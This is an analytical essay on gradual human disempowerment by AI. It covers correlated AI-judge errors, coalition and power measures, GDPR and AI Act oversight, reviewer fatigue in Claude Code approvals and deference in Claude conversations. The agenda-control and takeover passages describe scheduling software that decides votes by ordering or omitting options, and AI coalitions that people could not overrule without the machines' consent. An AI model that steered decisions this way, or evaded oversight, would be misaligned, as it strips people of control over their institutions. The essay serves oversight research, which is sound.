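*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines nine AI judges, which are models used to evaluate text. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker correlation among ten judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

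Combining judges' votes can add little accuracy, or even reduce it, compared with using the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of smaller models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote could not identify which one was right.

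None of these figures shows that a human panel would do better, since people who went to the same law school probably share mistakes too. A multiple-choice question can also have one wrong answer that almost everybody finds tempting. However, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models resemble one another on creative tasks much more than people do. This suggests people are more varied, at least when no single answer is correct.

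For the committee, suppose that each of two AI members is wrong about 10 per cent of contracts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 per cent of contracts. With a correlation of 0.39, the figure is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 = about 4.5 per cent

In each of those cases, one mistaken human is enough to pass a bad contract. The two systems together also provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Correlation therefore gives them more power while making their agreement less informative, which is a problem for a committee that finds a clear majority reassuring.

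### Choosing the order of votes

Agenda control can decide an outcome even if no AI system has a vote and every human votes freely. Suppose three councillors have money for only one project.

| Councillor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | School | Clinic | Tax cut |
| Ben | Clinic | Tax cut | School |
| Carla | Tax cut | School | Clinic |

Ana and Carla prefer the school to the clinic, Ana and Ben prefer the clinic to the tax cut, and Ben and Carla prefer the tax cut to the school. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

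The council votes on two options, then votes between the winner and the third. If it starts with the school and the clinic, the school wins and then loses to the tax cut. If it starts with the clinic and the tax cut, the clinic wins and then loses to the school. If it starts with the tax cut and the school, the tax cut wins and then loses to the clinic. The option left for the second vote always wins, so a scheduling program with access to the councillors' preferences can determine the outcome by setting the order.

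Meanwhile the coalitions don't change. Any two councillors form a minimal decisive coalition, and all three such pairs are made up of humans. Councillors could vote strategically, opposing their favourite in the first round to avoid a worse result later. But if all three voted strategically, each order would still lead to a different winner, and the program would only have to take their strategy into account.

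Cycles like this may be rare. If the clinic would beat each of the other two options, it wins whatever the order of the votes, but the program can still stop it by leaving it off the list. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

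One way to detect agenda control is to check who can get each option adopted. If nothing reaches the ballot without the program, adopting the clinic takes at least two councillors plus the program, and no group of humans can do it alone. If any councillor may add an option from the floor, two councillors are enough again. The program's remaining power then depends on whether anyone thinks of the clinic, which is harder to measure.

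### A single coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest using this state as a reference point for monitoring how far an institution is from irreversible loss. The committee in which three AI systems always vote alike has in effect reached this state, although two of its members are human.

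The end state closely resembles the dictatorship in a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that combine group members' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever the members prefer. He also required that the group ranking follow any unanimous preference, and that its order of any two options depend only on how the members rank those two. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) summarizes the result as showing that a voting rule generally cannot satisfy such reasonable conditions without making someone a dictator.

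A common proof of Arrow's theorem shows that, under its conditions, any decisive coalition of two or more members contains a smaller decisive one. Repeating this step leads to a single member whose preferences settle every outcome.

But this shrinking happens only in the proof. Arrow's theorem doesn't predict that parliaments will drift towards dictatorship, with or without AI. The three councillors avoid a dictator because majority rule sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking, as it did with the school, the clinic and the tax cut. RAND's *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* proposes that real political processes can reach stable decisions because they break at least one of Arrow's conditions. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists now study the trade-offs between the theorem's conditions rather than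 treating it as purely bad news. Claims that automation pushes institutions towards the end state therefore need separate evidence about automation.

An absolute monarch also satisfies the formal description of the end state, since she is a coalition of one and decides everything. Read literally, the description also fits a committee of five people who can act only by unanimous vote, because its single decisive coalition contains all five members. Nobody would call that a loss of human agency. The number of decisive coalitions is the same for a program in sole charge, a monarch and a unanimous committee. It therefore has to be used together with the coalition's composition, which identifies the program, and its size, which separates the monarch from the committee.

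### From a committee to a real institution

In larger bodies, the composition of minimal coalitions can make the humans' position look much weaker than it is. In a parliament of 100 members where 51 votes win and AI systems hold 10 seats, only about one in 2,100 of the roughly 10^29 minimal coalitions is all human. Yet the 90 humans can pass a law without any AI support if 51 of them, or 57 per cent, agree. In the five-seat committee with two AI members, one minimal coalition in ten is all human, but the humans can win alone only if all three agree. The share of humans who must agree is therefore a better guide to their position than the share of coalitions that are all human.

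The model works best where written rules fix who votes and how many votes win, as in parliaments, courts and company boards. An analyst can work out who formally has the power to settle an outcome there in an afternoon. Markets and cultures, which make up much of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, are harder to analyse because nobody votes on the price of bread or on which songs become popular. An analyst could estimate which large investors could move a price by acting together, but the estimate would depend on a disputed economic model.

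Even on a board, formal membership may be misleading, because some directors may only repeat what their software recommends, and the analyst has to find out which ones do. The analyst also has to include whoever can change the rules. If the town council can remove the committee's three AI members next month, humans still control the town even though they have lost control of the committee.

In June 2026 Boudreaux announced that he and his colleagues were working on "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. RAND does not appear to have published one yet. Boudreaux suggested some trends to watch, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many.

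These audits could be harder to design than tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because the same model may draft minutes in one town and award contracts in another. Neither town would learn much from a single score given at the model's release. An auditor could still test some of the parts separately, for example by giving several models the same 200 cases and counting the errors they share. She could also ask experienced staff to list options without using the software, then check which of those options are missing from the software's short list.

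### Power as success across many goals

Another approach starts from what a person could achieve, without first listing coalitions. Krueger's suggested definition of power, under which the housing officer with a short list fell from 1 to 0.4, comes from a measure called POWER. Alexander Turner and co-authors developed it in 2019 to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power. POWER averages over many goals, which gives it an advantage over asking people whether they are satisfied. Contented citizens of a society run by machines would score highly only if they could also have got something quite different had they wanted it.

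In the committee, this measure can be calculated from the Banzhaf index. Suppose a human member is equally likely to want a yes or a no, and the other members vote at random. If her vote changes the result, she gets what she wants. If it doesn't, she still gets it half the time by luck. Her rate of success is therefore 50 per cent plus half the probability that her vote matters. With five independent members, that probability is 37.5 per cent, so she succeeds about 69 per cent of the time. If two of the other members are AIs that always vote alike, her rate of success falls to 62.5 per cent, and with three it falls to 50 per cent.

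Someone with no influence still gets her way half the time by luck. An analyst who forgets to subtract that luck could credit people with a good deal of power they don't have.

A related measure, empowerment, is how much information a person's actions can carry about what happens next, whatever the person's goals. An officer who can reliably bring about any of five outcomes has log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, and one who can bring about either of two has 1 bit. The measure's weakness is that it counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so an officer who can choose only which of 32 typefaces to use for a refusal letter has 5 bits, more than either of the other two.

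Both measures also count possibilities that people may not know how to use. Krueger illustrated this problem with an unlabelled remote control for the universe. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that someone who writes sound waves directly in a programming language can in principle produce any sound, but a piano gives most people more musical power because its design suits human hands and ears. Krueger adds that formal notions of power are not necessarily a suitable objective for an AI system. A system built to maximise them might well give people options they don't know how to use.

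Nobody could calculate POWER for a country, since that would require a list of everything people might want, a weight for each goal, and a prediction of how everyone else would respond. Something close to it looks feasible for a single office. Researchers could give officers 50 invented claims, each with a correct outcome, and count how many they settle correctly with and without the software's short list. This would measure what the officers achieve in practice, which matters more here than what a perfect officer could do. It would not measure how much influence those officers, or the tenants, have over the rules.

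### Decision-energy

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a measure that could in principle cover a whole society. They call it decision-energy density and define it for each "node", which can be a person, an institution or an AI system:

decision-energy = rate × impact × reach

The rate is how many decisions the node generates in a given time, the impact is their average size, and the reach is the number of places or processes in which they take effect. Shu and Wei then multiply the result by the fraction of decisions that can change the world without being substantively reversed from outside, and call this the node's "control mass". The node with the largest control mass is the "sovereignty node". If that node is an AI with some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion, they consider the system's effective sovereignty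 to be AI-mediated.

In a hypothetical case, one program decides 100 housing claims a day in each of 20 towns, and each claim is worth 500 euros. For 30 per cent of the claims, officials have no real chance to reverse the program's decision. The housing minister makes one decision every 20 working days. Each is worth 10 million euros, affects 2,000 households and is never reversed.

| Unit of impact | Program | Minister | Sovereignty node |
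|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 100 × 500 × 20 × 0.3 = 300,000 | 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000 | Minister |
| Households | 100 × 1 × 20 × 0.3 = 600 | 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 | Program |

The two rows describe the same country, but the minister is sovereign when control is measured in euros and the program is sovereign when it is measured in households. Choosing weights for the share of automated decisions poses the same difficulty, but here the choice changes who counts as sovereign. The result also depends on what counts as a node. If the program's installation in each town is a separate node, each has a control mass of only 30 households, and the minister is sovereign by that measure too. Whether it is sensible to count the installations as one node depends on whether they make the same errors and answer to the same controller, which the formula doesn't take into account.

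Shu and Wei's account of why power would concentrate is more persuasive than their unit. A system can become central without being perfect. If it is fast, cheap and good enough, organisations send it more work and then adapt their other processes to it, which makes it more useful and attracts further work.

They also point out that rare errors add up. If each of N independent actions has probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such contribution is

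1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action has a one in 100,000 probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure in 100,000 actions is 63 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the evidence on language models suggests that their errors are correlated. The probability of at least one failure is also a poor guide to how large the failure would be. In the extreme case where all 100,000 actions always failed together, that probability would be only one in 100,000, but any failure would affect every action.

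Shu and Wei propose three boundaries to keep sovereignty with people. AI should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, should not directly control critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, and should not expand its own powers faster than a fixed rate without outside approval. They offer a theorem that these boundaries keep the sovereignty node human. Their argument establishes a ceiling on the AI's control mass, but it shows that this ceiling is below the human level only in areas where the boundaries already deny AI authority. A program that made millions of small, reversible decisions could respect all three boundaries and still have the largest control mass. The boundaries may still be good policy, since a society can survive many reversible mistakes.

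Shu and Wei accept that "energy" is a metaphor and that nobody has calibrated the model. For software operations, they suggest measuring the share of actions that AI tools initiate and how often people override them. A company could take both figures from its logs. The fraction of decisions that are never substantively reversed would be much harder to measure, and override rates alone don't reveal it. In the invented case, if that fraction rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the program also counts as sovereign when measured in euros.

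## When human approval is still a human decision

Human review is effective oversight if it would catch a wrong decision and change it. An officer who would sign a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one has only formal authority. A signature without such review is still useful because it identifies an official who must answer for the decision.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose one officer in a housing office reviews all of its program's recommendations, which cover 400 claims a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has just over a minute for each. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this problem as one of "span of control", the management term for how many workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents a human expert can oversee reliably without getting too tired. The limit will differ from task to task, but 400 housing claims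 a day is very likely too many.

More time would be useless without the right information, such as a tenant's income month by month instead of a yearly average. The officer also needs the competence to see why the monthly figures matter, and she may lose that if she never works out a claim herself. She needs the authority to change the outcome, because a comment that nobody reads won't change it. Finally, she has to be free to use that authority. If her manager makes her justify in writing every recommendation she rejects but none that she approves, she will probably approve more.

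An officer may hold back from challenging the program even if no manager interferes. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in experience and status so large that people stop communicating properly. A junior pilot may keep quiet about a captain's mistake, for example. They apply the idea to AI agents that fail to challenge a request, but it could also apply to an officer if the program is right much more often than she is. They also write about a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically once they accept an authority. Because it is reasonable to trust a reliable program, even a sensible officer's zone could grow with every good recommendation she sees.

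A weakness at any point limits what the rest can achieve. Suppose the officer reads half the files properly, notices 80 per cent of the errors in those files, and feels able to correct half of what she notices. The share of errors she corrects is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

or one in five. A training course that taught her to notice every error in the files she reads would raise this only to one in four. If she felt free to correct everything she noticed, it would rise to two in five. The council would therefore do better to deal with the manager first, although a training course is much easier to buy.

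### The SCHUFA ruling

European law already distinguishes, to some extent, between signing a decision and making it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as being able to contest the result and have a human intervene.

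The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee press a button at the end. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman identified as OQ, who failed to get a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

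The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, regardless of who formally made the refusal. The CJEU also feared a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not give her one because it didn't have the information.

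The Court looked at the score's influence rather than at who had formal authority, but it gave no percentage for how often a score must determine the decision. Even a bank whose clerks investigate every applicant might refuse nearly all of those with low scores, and OQ would still need to know what went into her score. The Court's approach therefore makes sense for protecting her, but it is less suited to finding out whether the clerks still decide anything.

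It is also less clear how the ruling applies when one council both runs the program and employs the officer who signs. The judges were worried that splitting the work between companies would leave the applicant without an explanation, and here there is only one organisation to ask. A court would probably have to examine what the officer contributes. Article 22 is of little use for many other collective decisions, because it protects a person whose data an organisation has processed. Software could shape a national budget that affects every tenant without making a decision about any particular tenant.

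### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for assessing claims to essential public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

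These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 covers information and the technical means to override a system fairly well. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A housing office could therefore explain every recommendation well, provide a stop button and a course on automation bias, and still give its officer 400 claims a day. This arguably breaches the duty of effective oversight, but the officer could not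 cite a specific limit from either article.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each catches one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If they always miss the same false matches, for example because the photographs are blurred, together they catch only 20 per cent.

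### The same override rate for good and bad reviewers

Suppose the housing program gets 2 per cent of its recommendations wrong, which is eight of the officer's 400 claims a day. If she catches one error in five, she overrides the program 1.6 times a day on average, or in 0.4 per cent of cases. A perfect reviewer using a better program, which errs in only 0.4 per cent of cases, would have the same override rate.

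| | Errors by the program per day | Share caught | Override rate | Errors that get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who catches one in five | 8 | 20% | 0.4% | 6.4 |
| Perfect reviewer with a better program | 1.6 | 100% | 0.4% | 0 |
| The same officer, more tired, with a worse program | 16 | 10% | 0.4% | 14.4 |

Even someone who rejected an average of 1.6 claims a day at random would have the same override rate. With the program that makes eight errors a day, that person would catch an error about once every six weeks.

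In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux emphasizes trends over time rather than single readings. Trends help if only one thing changes. But if the program gets worse while the officer gets tired, as in the last row of the table, her override rate stays flat and more than twice as many tenants get a wrong decision. A falling rate could also mean either a better program or a less attentive officer. To tell which, the office needs to know how often the program is wrong, and it usually relies on the officer to find that out.

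The average time per case doesn't show how a reviewer divides her attention. One reviewer might spend 67 seconds on every claim, while another with the same average might spend 30 seconds on each of 380 simple claims and 13 minutes on each of 20 difficult ones. The second approach is almost certainly better if the reviewer can recognise the difficult claims, but worse if the program mislabels them. A very short time can still prove that oversight has failed, because nobody can read a ten-page file in four seconds. A long time proves much less, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

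Boudreaux also wants to track the scope of a system's authority. Somebody usually writes this down, but the written scope can understate the system's influence. On paper, SCHUFA's score had no authority over loans. Counting tasks doesn't solve this, because a program that only chooses which families an inspector visits has more power over people's lives than one that does twenty clerical jobs.

### Planting errors

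An office can measure the officer's attention directly by planting errors in her cases. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage. If the housing office plants one wrong recommendation each working day for ten weeks, the officer who catches one error in five will find about 10 of the 50, and the perfect reviewer will find all of them. With a sample this small, a result of 10 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent, but that is precise enough to tell these two reviewers apart.

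The test also helps to estimate how good the program is. If the officer rarely rejects a correct recommendation, then

program's error rate = override rate / catch rate

For her, this gives 0.4 per cent divided by 0.2, or 2 per cent. But the planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are so obvious that she catches 60 per cent of them, the office will calculate an error rate of about 0.7 per cent and conclude that both she and the program are doing well.

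A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* accepts that such tests would probably catch many failures of oversight but objects that they focus on the expected ones. In the housing office, a tester could easily think of a missing signature or two swapped digits. A tester would plant an income wrongly divided by twelve only if somebody already knew that programs make this mistake. The office could partly reduce this problem by planting errors found in successful appeals, or by having staff work out a random sample of claims without seeing the program's recommendations. At five minutes a claim, 20 claims a week would take less than two hours, and any disagreement with the program could reveal a fault that nobody had anticipated.

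The comment also mentions institutional reasons for failure, such as fear of liability and slow responses to correctly identified problems. The officer might find every planted error and report the faulty division, but the legal department might worry that correcting it would mean admitting thousands of earlier mistakes. Her test results would be excellent, but tenants without an income would still get refusals. A better test therefore follows each error until the right letter goes out or the correction stalls, though it is likely to be less popular because it also tests the managers.

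### How closely people check

Older experiments with officials give some reason for optimism. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In an earlier experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants did not. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases had made officials more alert.

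Those experiments compared trust in machines with trust in human experts, but didn't test whether an official would notice a mistake in one recommendation after reviewing dozens of others. A more recent experiment came closer, though it involved a programming tool rather than benefit claims. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and asks for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command.

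Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but some of it may reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own projects were at risk. Programmers working on their own files might have checked the commands more carefully, although they might also have been in more of a hurry.

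Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which it made the default for many customers in August 2026, so it had an interest in finding that people review badly. Human reviewers did so poorly that they would still look bad after allowing for a moderate bias, but the study tested only one kind of tedious approval. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. A rejected plan did not necessarily contain an error, since the user may have had a change of mind. Still, people seem much more willing to disagree about what to do than about the next technical step.

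Many users have stopped approving individual steps. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier study by the company, in which new users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

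Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it could be better oversight. But an interruption, like an override, does not prove that someone caught an error. According to The Decoder, people said they were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and that Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much in 17 per cent. The Decoder also reports that outside Claude Code, where other companies connect the model to their own software, some form of human oversight covered 87 per cent of the agent's actions on simple tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes would probably be harder to find.

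### Fewer approvals

If people approve badly when a machine asks them hundreds of times a day, the obvious response is to ask less often. Anthropic warns against rules that require people to approve every action an agent takes, because they slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the agents, but its own experiment supports it.

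The housing officer could check a random 40 claims a day instead of all 400, giving her about 11 minutes for each. Those 40 contain 0.8 errors on average. If she catches 90 per cent, she corrects about 0.7 a day, fewer than the 1.6 she caught by skimming everything. More tenants would get a wrong decision at first. But over a week she would find three or four errors and have time to understand them, and she might discover that they all came from the division by twelve. Correcting the program would then prevent that error in every claim. This works only if many errors share a cause and somebody acts on what she finds. The other 360 claims would also become openly automated decisions, and the council would need a legal basis for them under Article 22.

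Tomašev and colleagues suggest matching the amount of oversight to the task, with tighter control over actions that people can't undo. A refusal that leads to an eviction would get the 11 minutes, while a reminder letter might get none. The order of work matters too. Boudreaux told RAND that he writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An office could do the same with its difficult claims by hiding the recommendation until the officer has recorded a view, although this would use up some of the time the program was bought to save.

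### Deference in conversations with Claude

People also hand over judgement in private, where no employer gives them a quota. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. The lead researchers worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

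| Potential for | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance |
| Distorted actions | A user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to Claude |

Severe cases were rare. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the share of affected conversations rose to about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1 per cent for software development.

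Some users showed signs of having acted on Claude's responses. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

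AI models did the classification. A small version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

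To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

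Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was above average even when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed regret about their actions or value judgements. An office that asked its staff whether they were happy with the software's advice could therefore get its best scores from the staff whom the software had misled.

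### From individual deference to collective loss

The total of 76,000 conversations should not be read as a measure of how much control humanity has lost. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as disempowering in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and people who navigate by satellite have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Most of the worrying conversations concerned partners, families and health. Someone who lets Claude write a message to her former husband may regret it badly, but she has not given up control of a public decision such as a law or a budget.

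When people defer to a machine, the effect on a collective decision depends on whether they defer in the same direction and on how close the result is. Suppose a million people vote, and candidate A would beat candidate B by 505,000 to 495,000. Of these voters, 20,000 who would have split evenly ask a chatbot whom to choose and follow its recommendation. If its recommendations also split evenly, the totals don't change, although 20,000 people have let a machine decide for them. If it recommends B to all 20,000, 10,000 votes move from A to B, and B wins by 505,000 to 495,000.

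Society can also lose control without anyone being situationally disempowered. The insurer who dismisses her claims reviewers because a rival has done so may understand her position, hold values that are her own, and dislike what she is doing, but competition has removed the option she would have preferred. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment is more structural and lasting than anything they measured, because it narrows the ways people can influence their institutions.

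Sharma and colleagues see one way the two could connect. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their human members approve work that doesn't reflect what they value, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people still approve all of it. The study has no data on this because it looked at single conversations, not organisations. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow the work after the conversation ends and find out whether anyone who handles it later could still reject it. They could start with politics, where Sharma and colleagues note that members of the British House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write their speeches.

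## Points of no return: why delegated decisions may be hard to take back

A member of parliament who lets AI write her speeches can go back to writing them herself next week, though she may be out of practice. If every delegation were this easy to undo, gradual disempowerment would hardly count as a catastrophic risk, since people could change course once they noticed the damage. But a society could pass a point of no return, after which people could no longer realistically take decisions back. Some definitions of disempowerment require the loss of power to be permanent, without specifying what would make it permanent.

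### Decline without a warning

Suppose 40 officers in a housing office can work out a claim by hand. After the office buys a program to do this, four of them leave each year and nobody replaces them. If the office later wants to rebuild the skill, each new officer has to spend a year training beside an experienced one, so the number of officers who have it can at most double every year.

| Years since the purchase | Officers left | Years needed to get back to 40 |
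|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible without outside help |

The office loses four officers in the tenth year, just as it did in the first, so a graph of staff numbers would be a straight line. But recovery takes longer with each of the first nine years, and then becomes impossible. Finding a point of no return therefore requires knowing how recovery works as well as how fast the decline is.

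An office that has lost the skill to make decisions itself can relearn it if the next town still has a few officers who can train others, so a point of no return for one office is seldom one for the country. It could become one if every town automated in the same decade, which might well happen if towns buy the same program for the same reasons.

### Skills, institutions, costs and consent

In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might be unable to take back decisions they have delegated. They may have lost the necessary skills, the systems may be too costly and complex to remove, and any AI systems in charge would have to agree to hand power back. Moon and Boudreaux add that the institutions and political standing people would need may no longer exist by then. For example, a profession that has disappeared can't go on strike or send anyone to testify before parliament.

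An office can keep its skilled officers and still lose the arrangements that let them act. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on societies' control over their AI, uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to turn a well-founded challenge into a change of practice. This requires a place to record evidence, access to the responsible authority, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the practical power to carry it out. An advisory panel doesn't provide this if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. Formal power isn't enough either. In one of the review's examples, a hospital committee can order staff to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it.

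Removing a program also gets more expensive as other systems come to depend on it. In the first year, a council might only have to cancel a contract, but ten years later the payments office, the fraud unit and the courts may all use the program's files, and the council would have to rebuild those connections too. This dependence is a weaker barrier to removal than a lost skill, because governments do sometimes replace old computer systems, at enormous cost. The review suggests keeping experienced staff, using systems that can exchange data, testing a move to another system in advance and maintaining a fallback service. A council that pays for these measures will look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong, and the review accepts that they may reduce efficiency in the short term.

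In the formal end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe, if the coalition that decides everything consists of machines, people could not take decisions back without the machines' consent. At present, the consent needed is mostly that of humans, who may have their own reasons to keep a system. A minister may like a system that lets her cut spending without arguing with officials, and a supplier will rarely recommend cancelling its own contract.

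People also need to know where a decision was made before they can take it back. Shu and Wei argue that as automated decision paths multiply, people can trace a smaller share of important actions to a human decision-maker. This holds only if the number of human-written paths grows more slowly, which seems likely. A housing office might refuse a tenant because of one program's score, which came from a second program's estimate, which came from a third program's data. The tenant might win her case against the office without changing anything.

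### Park, Kim and Han's model

A steady process can also have a tipping point if losing a skill gives people a reason to delegate more. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this feedback with three quantities. H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of the AI. One equation gives the rate at which capability changes:

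dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part of the equation before −β describes learning, whose speed depends on α. People learn faster if they already know something (H + ε), more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H), and only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows someone who has forgotten everything to start learning again. The last term describes forgetting, which increases with the forgetting rate β, how much people know, and how much they delegate.

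Another equation gives the rate at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more if the AI is better than they are and less if it is worse, and γ is how strongly they respond to the difference. The second term is social pressure, where D̄ is the average share that everyone delegates and δ is how strongly people copy it. The factors D and (1 − D) keep the share between 0 and 1.

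Suppose the paper's baseline rates apply (0.05 for α, 0.03 for β, and 0.5 for both γ and δ), and people have a capability of 0.8, delegate 10 per cent of their tasks and have access to an AI with a K of 0.9. In the first step, learning adds about 0.007 to their capability and forgetting removes about 0.002, so they are still improving. But delegation also rises by almost a percentage point, and it keeps accelerating. If they delegated half their tasks at the same capability, learning would add 0.004 per step and forgetting would remove 0.012.

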